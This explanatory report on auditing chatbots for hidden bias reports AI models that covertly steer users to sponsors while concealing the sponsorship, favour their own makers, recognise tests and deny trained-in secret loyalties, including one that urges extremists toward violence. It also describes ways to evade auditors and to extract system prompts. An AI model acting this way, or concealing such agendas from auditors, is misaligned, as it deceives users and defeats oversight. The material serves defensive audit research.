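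Their controls are worth copying. They rotated the questions among several accounts with the same settings, turned off memory and chat history, opened a fresh browser for each trial, and submitted matching requests within seconds of each other. They also asked at most 150 questions in any three-hour period to respect usage limits and avoid bot detection.

Each account and each day should contribute equally to both groups, so that an update to the model affects both alike. This matters most in long studies, such as one in which, according to Fortune (2025), a team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. The language of the prompt matters too, since Chang, Weener and Chen (2025) found in *Do language models favor their home countries?* that it changed how favourably models rated world leaders.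 Region matters particularly for commercial steering, because developers sell advertising market by market.

### How many answers are enough

The number of answers depends mainly on the size of the difference. If p₁ is the neutral rate, p₂ the suspected rate and p̄ their average, each group needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference (the power) at 80%. With rates of 20% and 30%, the top of the fraction is about 2.93 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs about 293 answers. The dishwasher test therefore takes 586 answers, or about twelve hours at Wang and colleagues' pace.

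Small biases take far more answers to detect. A rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 per group, so a developer can hide a slight bias from most outsiders. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 293 times gives a precise estimate for that wording, but little information about other wordings.

Testing many brands raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 brands at the 5% level and the assistant favours none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the auditor tests each brand at the 0.25% level. With 293 answers per group, the chance of detecting a real ten-point bias then falls from 80% to about 41%. Getting back to 80% takes about 559 answers per group.

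Two other corrections lose less power than Bonferroni. The Holm method ranks the results from strongest to weakest and tests the strongest at 5% divided by 20, the next at 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, and suits a broad survey in which a few mistakes are tolerable. Wang and colleagues used it for 63 comparisons. Holm is the better choice for an accusation against a named company. An auditor can also use a first round to pick the brand with the most suspicious results, then collect new answers and test only that brand at the full 5%.

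### Measured steering towards sponsors

In the largest test of sponsored recommendations, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models the motive directly, telling them in the system prompt that they worked for a flight-booking company and should favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's existing preference for an airline would not be mistaken for obedience to a sponsor. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

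Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These figures measure how readily models follow a commercial instruction, and are not evidence that any developer has issued one.

In a second experiment, where the customer asked for a different airline, Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. An audit that checked only for false statements would have missed this. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor in more than 90% of trials even when told to serve only the customer, so a reassuring system prompt does not prove that the answers are fair.

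The customer's apparent wealth also made a large difference. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. With a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. An auditor who always posed as a student on a tight budget would have found very little steering.

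The form of a question can also hide a model's bias toward sponsored options. When the researchers added a short request for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the other two. Such a request helps travellers but can mislead auditors, who like to ask for tables because they are easy to score. The request for the cheapest flight probably caused some of the drop. Even so, auditors should ask questions the way ordinary customers do.

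Customers are poor at detecting hidden promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column gives the average share of correct identifications, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

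| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Concealment roughly halved the sponsor's gain over the search page, but the rate was still nearly double the search page's. Only 14.6% of the people in that group reported any bias, so the absence of complaints is almost no evidence that an assistant is neutral. An auditor who knew which books to watch could have established the difference with about 100 shoppers per group. Labels did not solve the problem either, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The experiment did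 not show that shoppers ended up with books they valued less, because people in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

Companies say that advertising in their chatbots is mostly separate from the answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collects their statements. OpenAI may show ads below ChatGPT's answers to eligible users on its Free and Go plans, and says the ads do not influence the answers. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answer and selects them using the whole conversation. In some markets, Google can also show ads inside AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The paper's authors knew of no publicly documented product with an open auction for placing sponsored content in the generated text itself.

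OpenAI's assurance is specific enough to test. A tester could stay on one plan and track how answers treat a set of brands, some of which begin to advertise during the study. If answers favour those brands only after their campaigns start, the brands' popularity is unlikely to be the reason. Comparing free users with paying ones would be a bad design, because the two groups may get different models.

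Measuring the general quality of an assistant's answers will not reveal advertising in them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that prompting models to insert personalised ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks. An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks before recommending anything, a possibility that *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines. For example, an assistant that asks a shopper about noise but never about price has already narrowed the choice. Auditors should therefore save the whole conversation.

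### Models on their makers' controversies

In the sponsorship studies, researchers measured a bias they had planted themselves, whereas Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for bias in models as their developers had released them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 prompts, such as one asking whether the story was a reason to boycott the company. Judge models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, substance and completeness.

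Some models are more favourable to every company, and some stories are worse than others, so the researchers' statistical model allows for the average score of each answering model, story, prompt and judge. It estimates how much more favourable a company's models are when the story concerns that company. The researchers call this partiality and measure it from −1 to 1. At 1, a model would be as favourable as possible about its maker and as harsh as possible about everyone else.

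Partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. All four results were highly significant after a Holm correction for seven tests. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant effect. Even xAI's figure is about 15% of the scale, too small for a reader to notice in a single answer. DeepSeek and Alibaba had relatively few stories, so their estimates may depend more on which stories were chosen.

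Because the study registered its plan in advance, readers can also see what went wrong. Two scoring guides had their scales backwards, and the plan was inconsistent about which statistical test to use. The researchers reversed the two scales and reported the more conservative test. The choice of test did not change which companies' results were significant.

At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model tested was the least biased. Developers may be reducing the bias, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test, usually when the story was too recent for their training data. A keyword search also flagged doubts that a story was real in 22% of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic, against 9% of their answers about other companies. However, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were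 the only models in the study that sometimes reminded users who had made them. The data do not show whether any of the companies intended the bias.

This study and the dishwasher test both start with a named beneficiary and look for a pattern across many answers. An older experiment, *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024), measured how well a reader can identify the beneficiary from a single text. One model played a lobbyist and wrote amendments to real American bills to secretly benefit a particular company. A second model, the critic, ranked a list of 4 to 12 companies by how much they stood to gain. Guessing would have picked the right company 8% to 25% of the time. On first drafts, the critic ranked the right company first in 43% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

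The lobbyist then read the critic's explanation and revised the text, up to twice, and the critic's success rate fell by 14 to 42 percentage points. Both were 2024 models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the exact rates are out of date. Rehearsal probably still helps, though, and a developer can rehearse against any auditor whose methods it knows. The critic also had a list that always contained the right answer. An auditor without such a list has a harder search and needs more open-ended methods.

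### Innocent explanations and unreliable baselines

An assistant's preference for a popular product can look like sponsorship. If reviewers on the web love Brand A, an honest assistant may well choose it 30% of the time, and the 293 answers per group will only confirm that the name matters. Comparison models help because they were trained on many of the same reviews. The auditor runs both versions of the prompt on the suspect model and on a comparison model, then checks whether Brand A's advantage over Brand B is larger on the suspect model. Finke and Casper's measure of partiality follows the same logic. This test needs more answers because there are now four groups, and each adds its own random variation. If only the suspect model has a ten-point bias, the test needs about 540 answers in each group.

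This comparison can also give false reassurance. Developers train on overlapping web pages, and sometimes on the output of each other's models. A sponsor's bias could spread between model families, as the pro-British one did in the Phantom Transfer experiment, and shrink the difference between the suspect and its comparison models. Using models from several unrelated developers reduces the risk. A downloaded copy of an older open-weight model also helps, because nothing released later can have altered it.

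Judge models can have their own biases. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o had to match words with either GPT or Gemini, it most often assigned all the positive words to GPT and all the negative ones to Gemini. Finke and Casper used judges from all seven companies, did not tell them which model had written an answer, and found no sign that the judges were more lenient toward stories about their own makers. An auditor can also replace brand names with codes before scoring. Judges that agree may still share a blind spot, so people need to read a sample. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with their automatic scoring on 98.7% of them, but most of their questions had fixed answers, and it is harder to judge whether a description of a dishwasher is flattering.

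### When the developer recognises the auditor

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has already adapted a product to the people inspecting it, according to internal documents obtained by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025). Japanese regulators were using Meta's public Ad Library to look for scam advertisements. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They wanted such material to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". According to a memo, the searches turned up no scams in the last four days of the campaign, and Meta later used the tactic in other countries. A spokesperson said the deletions weren't misleading because they removed the ads from the whole platform. But once Meta has removed the scams that a particular search finds, that search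 no longer measures how common scams are elsewhere on the platform.

An AI developer could do the same with less effort by changing a few answers instead of the model. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how few answers it would need to change when a regulator checks whether a model gives favourable decisions to two groups of people at similar rates. The minimum is the amount by which the gap between the rates exceeds the regulator's limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 400 questions split evenly and a gap one percentage point over the limit, the developer would need to change at least two answers.

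The dishwasher test is almost as fragile. Suppose the assistant recommends Brand A in 88 of 293 answers and Brand B in 59. If the developer recognises the test and switches nine of the 88 to another machine, the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

One defence is to include control questions whose normal answers the auditor knows, perhaps from an account that the developer cannot link to the audit. If the developer alters m of n answers and cannot tell k controls from the rest, the chance of catching at least one altered control is 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With nine alterations among 586 answers, 50 controls give a 54% chance. If the developer recognises half of the controls, the chance falls to about 32%. The formula assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots' answers vary, so a single changed answer proves little, and the auditor has to compare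 how often each answer appears on the account the developer knows is the auditor's and on unlinked accounts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops a related check, which compares a company's answers with what the auditor has reason to expect. It works only if the company does not know exactly what the auditor expects.

Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger protection. The company answers many more questions than the regulator needs, and the regulator retrieves some of the answers using encryption that hides which ones it took. A dishonest company would have to falsify answers across the whole set to be safe, which makes the fraud easier to detect. The method requires the company to take part, so it suits a regulator who can compel it to. An outside auditor can only imitate the method by mixing test questions with ordinary ones, varying the wording and spreading the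 questions over many accounts.

Several auditors working together can spread the questions even more widely, but a company could secretly control one of them and feed false results into the shared total. To defend against this, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that each auditor report over many rounds, so that the honest ones can check new results against earlier ones.

Auditors should also keep some of their questions unpublished. Once the results are out, the developer can fix the model's answers to the published questions, just as Meta cleaned up the results of the regulators' searches. If the bias then disappears from those answers but remains in answers to the unpublished questions, the developer has probably changed only how the model responds to the published ones.

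## Searching for a hidden agenda the auditor cannot name

The dishwasher test works because the auditor already suspects Brand A. An auditor may have only a general worry, for example about a chatbot whose maker has close ties to a government. They then have to discover who benefits, what the model does for them and what triggers it, using only questions and answers. In experiments on test models, auditors' success rates have ranged from zero to more than half of attempts.

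### Getting past a denial

The obvious first step is to ask the model directly whom it secretly serves, when, and how. This takes almost no effort, but a developer who wants to hide a behaviour can train the model to deny it. With the other techniques, the auditor changes the form of the conversation to try to get around the denial.

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model finish it. A language model continues the text it is given, so an opening that already admits to an agenda makes a denial less likely. Lamerton and Roger used openings that ended with "My loyalty is to". In one variant, the opening imitates a private notepad, in case the model writes there what it would not tell the user.

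An auditor can also drop the chat format and give the model plain text to complete, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". If the developer trained the model to hide its agenda only when playing the assistant character, the completion may reveal it.

Another technique makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. A chat model's input contains markers showing whose turn it is. If the auditor inserts the marker for the user's turn, the model writes a likely user message. These invented users can resemble the people in the training conversations, and so hint at the activation condition.

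Sampling many such users shows what they have in common. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had a helper model generate up to 100 different settings at a time, and the model under audit invented a user for each. Two of their test models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Auditing agents rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But the models repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with those samples the agents identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

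A chat app allows only direct questioning. The other techniques require control over the exact text the model receives, and a developer can leave that control out of its API. An auditor can use all of the techniques on a downloaded open-weight model.

### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used example. A researcher writes a short seed instruction that describes a scenario or a suspicion. The auditor model turns it into a full conversation, inventing the user, any documents and the results of any software tools. It reacts to the target model's replies, and can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

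By January 2026 Petri had 181 standard seeds. Most of them test for misbehaviour such as sabotage or deceiving users, and would not lead an auditor to discover that a model secretly promotes a sponsored soft drink. The seeds are also public, so a developer can prepare a model for them.

Models often notice that a Petri scenario is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together they produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. A later add-on runs the tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software, which outside auditors seldom have.

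Petri's scores also depend heavily on the information given to the auditor model, even when the target model stays the same. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how readily models cheat on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related test. Most of that rise came from a summary of the test, which described the kind of cheating to look for. For another pairing, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor received a real codebase to imitate. A Petri score therefore means little unless the auditor runs the same configuration on comparison models.

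### A loyalty that the audits missed

Lamerton and Roger's test models had 1.5, 7 or 32 billion parameters, and each was secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

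The researchers audited each model at five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five fixed techniques: direct questioning, prefilling the answer, prefilling a private notepad, completing plain text, and letting the model write the user's turns. For each technique they wrote ten prompts and ran each three times, for a total of 30 completions. They counted a detection only if the model displayed the behaviour or described it correctly, including the politician and the condition. The table gives the result of the most successful technique for each model.

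| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition as well | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the condition | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| Both the beneficiary and the condition | 13% | 20% | 33% |

Knowing the activation condition did not help without the beneficiary's name. This may be because the fixed prompts mostly asked about the loyalty instead of acting out the conversation that would trigger it. Neither kind of prefilling detected anything on these three models until the auditor knew both the condition and the beneficiary. Three other models, whose training data contained a smaller share of examples of the loyalty, were even harder to catch. When the auditor knew the beneficiary, no technique exceeded about 3% on them.

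Petri did no better when the auditor didn't know the beneficiary's name. The researchers ran 20 automated audits for each model at each level. At the first three levels, people who read the transcripts found no loyal behaviour. Even when the auditor knew who the beneficiary was, the judges' scores for the trained models were close to those for untrained ones.

When Petri's auditor knew both the beneficiary and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, probably because it was going along with an insistent user. An auditor without the untrained original for comparison could easily have concluded that a model with no loyalty had one.

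The matched-pair test can also expose this kind of error, by swapping the beneficiary's name for another politician's. On the 7-billion-parameter model, with the condition known, the fixed techniques produced a detection in 18% of attempts for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. With only 50 attempts per name, the gap is only suggestive. Confirming a difference between 18% and 6% would take about 114 attempts per name.

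False confessions are also a problem, because a model pressed to say whom it secretly serves may well make up an answer. A judge model flagged 106 of the answers to the fixed prompts as successful detections, but a manual check confirmed only 71. The researchers could reject the other 35 because they knew the true loyalty, which an outside auditor would not know.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations from each of three training sets and asked a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each one was. In the set where 12.5% of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating came from that part. Where the share was about 3%, one of the three with the worst rating did. A single correct hit would be enough to start an investigation, but an outsider would normally need a legal order to see the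 data. The method also depends on the harmful examples looking harmful, and the Phantom Transfer experiment showed that a developer can avoid this.

### What zero findings rule out

A result of 0 out of 30 sounds more reassuring than it is. If each answer has a probability p of revealing the behaviour, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10% and n is 30, the chance of a clean result is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 clean answers only just rule out a true rate of 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate of 5% would produce a clean result 21% of the time. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3 divided by n, which gives 10% for 30 answers and 2% for the 150 answers from all five techniques together. It takes about 300 clean answers to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

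The real limit is higher here, because the 30 answers came from only ten prompts. It also applies only to the prompts the auditor used. At each of the first three levels of knowledge, the auditor detected nothing in 150 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, yet the model encouraged extremists in 70% of the relevant conversations. Asking the same questions ten times as often would have lowered the calculated limit to 0.2% without helping the auditor find the behaviour.

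Sampling requests that resemble real use solves this in principle, but the sample must be very large if the behaviour is rare. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one affected answer, and would then have to recognise it.

### Why AuditBench found more

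Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

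| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one special technique with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus prefilling with prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's turn with prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus plain-text completion with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |

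The special techniques helped only when a helper model wrote the prompts in bulk. Without the helper, the agent never used plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose openings that the audited model would have written anyway. The helper tried up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the answers, so the agent didn't have to judge which prompts to try.

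Tools that read the model's internal activations did worse than the black-box tools. Their output was long and noisy, and the agent struggled to turn it into a hypothesis. In one case, a tool pointed to programming-contest problems, which was the right area for a model that faked its solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The black-box tools returned ordinary text, which a language model can interpret more easily. A stronger agent might make better use of both kinds.

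Petri's summaries slightly lowered the success rate because they distracted the agent. When the agent read them, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read them, it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. The summaries did help the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without.

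How a model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools used to audit it. Half the models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and half from conversations displaying it. On the models trained on documents, plain-text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because those models had learned from plain text. The hardest models had learned from conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Average success on them was 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer hiding commercial steering seems more likely to train on example conversations than on documents describing its own misconduct, so the 22.2% figure is probably the better guide to such a case.

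AuditBench's results still look much better than Lamerton and Roger's, mostly because the behaviours were easier to trigger. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a scale from behaviour that needs a narrow trigger to behaviour that can appear in almost any context. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond are at the broad end, and the agents found them reliably through ordinary chat. The loyalty to a politician is close to the narrow end, where even a good question reveals nothing unless it meets the trigger condition.

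The scoring also differed. AuditBench gave credit if at least one of ten guesses was correct after a whole investigation, while Lamerton and Roger scored individual answers. A technique that works in 10% of answers will probably produce at least one detection in 30 attempts. The two sets of percentages are therefore not directly comparable, though the difference in scoring does not explain the zeros.

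AuditBench also could not measure false accusations, because every one of its models had a planted behaviour and the agent had instructions to find it. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) show in *Distill to Detect* how serious the problem can be. They gave a small model a hidden preference for Fanta, which is close to real commercial steering, and ran 30 sessions with each of two auditing agents. Both agents knew to look for some kind of preference. Petri, with seeds and scoring rewritten for the purpose, named Fanta in 33% of sessions, and the AuditBench agent did so in 17%.

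In about a quarter of sessions on this model and a similar one that favoured owls, the agents reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If a false finding appears in 25% of sessions, ten sessions have a 94% chance of producing at least one false finding, so an auditor who accuses the developer whenever an agent reports a bias in any session would almost always make an accusation. It is better to treat an agent's report as a suspicion and test it on fresh questions, as with the dishwashers.

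### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

An auditor could collect a large number of the model's ordinary answers and have a judge model look for manipulation, instead of questioning the model about its loyalties. Srivastav and colleagues tested this with their ten categories of hidden intention: commercial manipulation, strategic vagueness, over-cautious refusals, false authority, invented consensus, unsafe code, political manipulation, telling users what they already believe, emotional manipulation, and disinformation. They used ten judge models and 4,000 prompts, half of them designed to bring out one of the behaviours.

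Judges did better when they knew the category. GPT-4.1 caught 88% of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones when its instructions described the category, compared with 80% and 19% when its instructions were general. Without the category, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66% of the clean ones. All these judges date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

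Even a much better judge would raise mostly false alarms if manipulation were rare. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of manipulative answers that the judge catches. Let f be the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags, and π the prevalence, the share of all answers that are manipulative. The proportion of alarms that are correct is then

s × π ÷ [s × π + f × (1 − π)]

A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 95% of manipulative answers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 1% of answers are manipulative, then among 10,000 answers the judge catches 95 of the 100 manipulative ones and also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. If 0.1% of answers are manipulative, only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

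The same formula estimates how much prior knowledge helps. At a prevalence of 1%, about 4% of GPT-4.1's alarms would be correct with general instructions, and about 8% if it were told the category, so more than nine in ten would be false even then.

Testing the model again helps more. If the first alarm has a 16% chance of being correct, and a second test with the same accuracy also comes out positive, the chance rises to about 78%. The second test must be independent of the first, so asking the model new questions on the same subject is better than having another judge read the same answer.

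An auditor can also ignore the individual alarms and compare their rate between models. In the example, the judge flags 5.9% of the suspect model's answers and would flag 5.0% of a clean comparison model's. Distinguishing those rates takes about 10,000 answers from each model, provided the judge makes false alarms equally often on both. The comparison could reveal that something is wrong without identifying the problem.

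### The value of a clean result and of a list of names

A clean audit is more reassuring the more likely it was to find the behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has built in a hidden agenda. If the audit would find such an agenda 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never flags a model without one, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 10%. If the agenda is as narrow as the loyalty to the politician and the auditor doesn't know the politician's name, the chance of detection is close to zero and the estimate stays at about 20%. A clean open-ended search is therefore moderate evidence against a bias that affects many conversations, but almost no evidence against a narrow one.

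When an audit finds no hidden agenda, the report should state what the auditor looked for, how many different prompts they used, and whether the same method had found a comparable behaviour in a test model. Without that last check, a reader cannot tell whether the audit found nothing because the model is honest or because the method doesn't work.

A list of likely beneficiaries improves the odds of finding a hidden agenda more than extra questions do. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of plausible beneficiary and activation condition, but each combination might need 20 automated audits. Testing the 25 high-priority beneficiaries that Banerjee counts worldwide under, say, 40 possible conditions would take 20,000 audits. An auditor who suspects one developer might have only five names to test, which reduces the total to 4,000. The auditor can swap these names within each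 scenario to get a comparison group.

The auditor can narrow the conditions in a similar way, by asking when the beneficiary would gain most from a biased answer. A sponsor gains when someone is about to buy, and a politician when someone is deciding how to vote. The auditor should act out those situations in full. A developer can still escape detection by choosing an obscure beneficiary or a condition that nobody would guess, but the beneficiary also gains less from a condition that few users meet.

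## Recovering the hidden instructions given to a model

If the developer put the deception in the system prompt, an auditor may be able to read it directly, as a Grok 3 user did. Getting a model to print something that looks like its prompt is often easy. Most of the work is confirming that the text is real, complete and in use.

### Why a model can repeat its prompt

A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Labels mark who wrote each part, but the model learns to rank the developer's instructions above the user's only through training, which sometimes fails. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models. Each system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, and an AI agent steered by a researcher tried to talk the model into revealing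 the code. The agent got the code from 296 models, often by switching to another language, usually French. A model counted as leaking if it revealed the code even once, so the result does not show how often any of these models would leak.

The security organisation OWASP advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note. They also cite a study of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT, which found that 92.2% were open to system prompt extraction.

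### Where to find the text

The best copy of a hidden prompt is one the model did not help produce. Some companies publish their prompts. Others expose them by accident, as WhatsApp did in its help pages, or ship them inside software that runs on the user's computer. Outsiders have read the prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by decompiling the package Anthropic distributes. A file like this shows exactly what the company wrote, but not whether the live service still uses it.

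Otherwise the auditor has to ask the model for its instructions, which may breach the service's terms of use. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort such requests into classes in *Just Ask*. Some ask for the answer in another form, such as a translation or a structured file. Others exploit the model's training to be helpful, by claiming authority or offering something in return. Longer approaches start with harmless questions and work towards the prompt over several messages. Of the 41 models they tested, 33 described their instructions after a single request to reflect on them, and the other eight needed a longer conversation.

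Reported success rates vary widely, mostly because researchers define success differently. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, sent up to 105 requests for each of several hundred mostly short prompts and counted a success when they recovered at least 90% of the text. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) required a score of at least 0.9 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, counted how many of a prompt's key terms they recovered, such as the names of tools and the rules for using them.

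| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts at least 90% recovered from GPT-4 | 86% |
| *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* | Prompts recovered with a similarity of 0.9, no defence | 45.5–87% |
| The same, with any of three defences | As above | 0–0.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Models whose answers agreed with each other | 100% |
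| Zheng and colleagues, on four leading models with known prompts | Average similarity to the real prompt | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues, best method on GPT-4o | Key terms recovered | 31% |

The defences in the 2025 tests included a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that such an instruction lowered average similarity by only 6%, from 0.72 to 0.68. The two results are compatible because a similarity of 0.72 would already have counted as a failure in the 2025 tests. A defended model may still reveal the gist of its instructions without revealing their wording.

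Hidden instructions have also become harder to extract from products. Li and colleagues found that extraction worked less well as prompts grew from about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 4,000, and less well still when the service hid the intermediate steps and showed only the final answer. An agent that clicks buttons on the user's behalf may show almost no text.

### Inferring instructions from ordinary answers

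A hidden prompt affects what a model writes even when the model refuses to reveal it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) introduced a method that trains a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities the first assigns to possible next words. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from many successive words instead of one. Their method exactly recovered 60% of hidden programming requests given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, but only 22% on the newer Llama 3 Instruct. Chat apps do not display these probabilities, so the method suits open-weight models and some APIs.

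Other methods use only the text of the answers. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs five answers, while the older method output2prompt needed 64. But text alone gives much less detail. When Li and colleagues tried output2prompt on GPT-4o with four questions per prompt, it recovered fewer than 1% of the key terms.

A model's answers can still reveal the subject of a hidden instruction. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but a second model choosing between two options identified it up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger orders to hide the word made the models avoid its subject so carefully that the avoidance revealed it. This kind of inference can suggest topics for an auditor to test, but it cannot recover the instruction's wording for the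 auditor to quote.

### How models invent prompts

Language models can write a convincing system prompt for almost any product. Collections of leaked prompts have been public for years, so the training data probably contain many examples. A model asked for its instructions may recite them, summarise them, describe how it usually behaves, or make something up, and all four responses can look alike.

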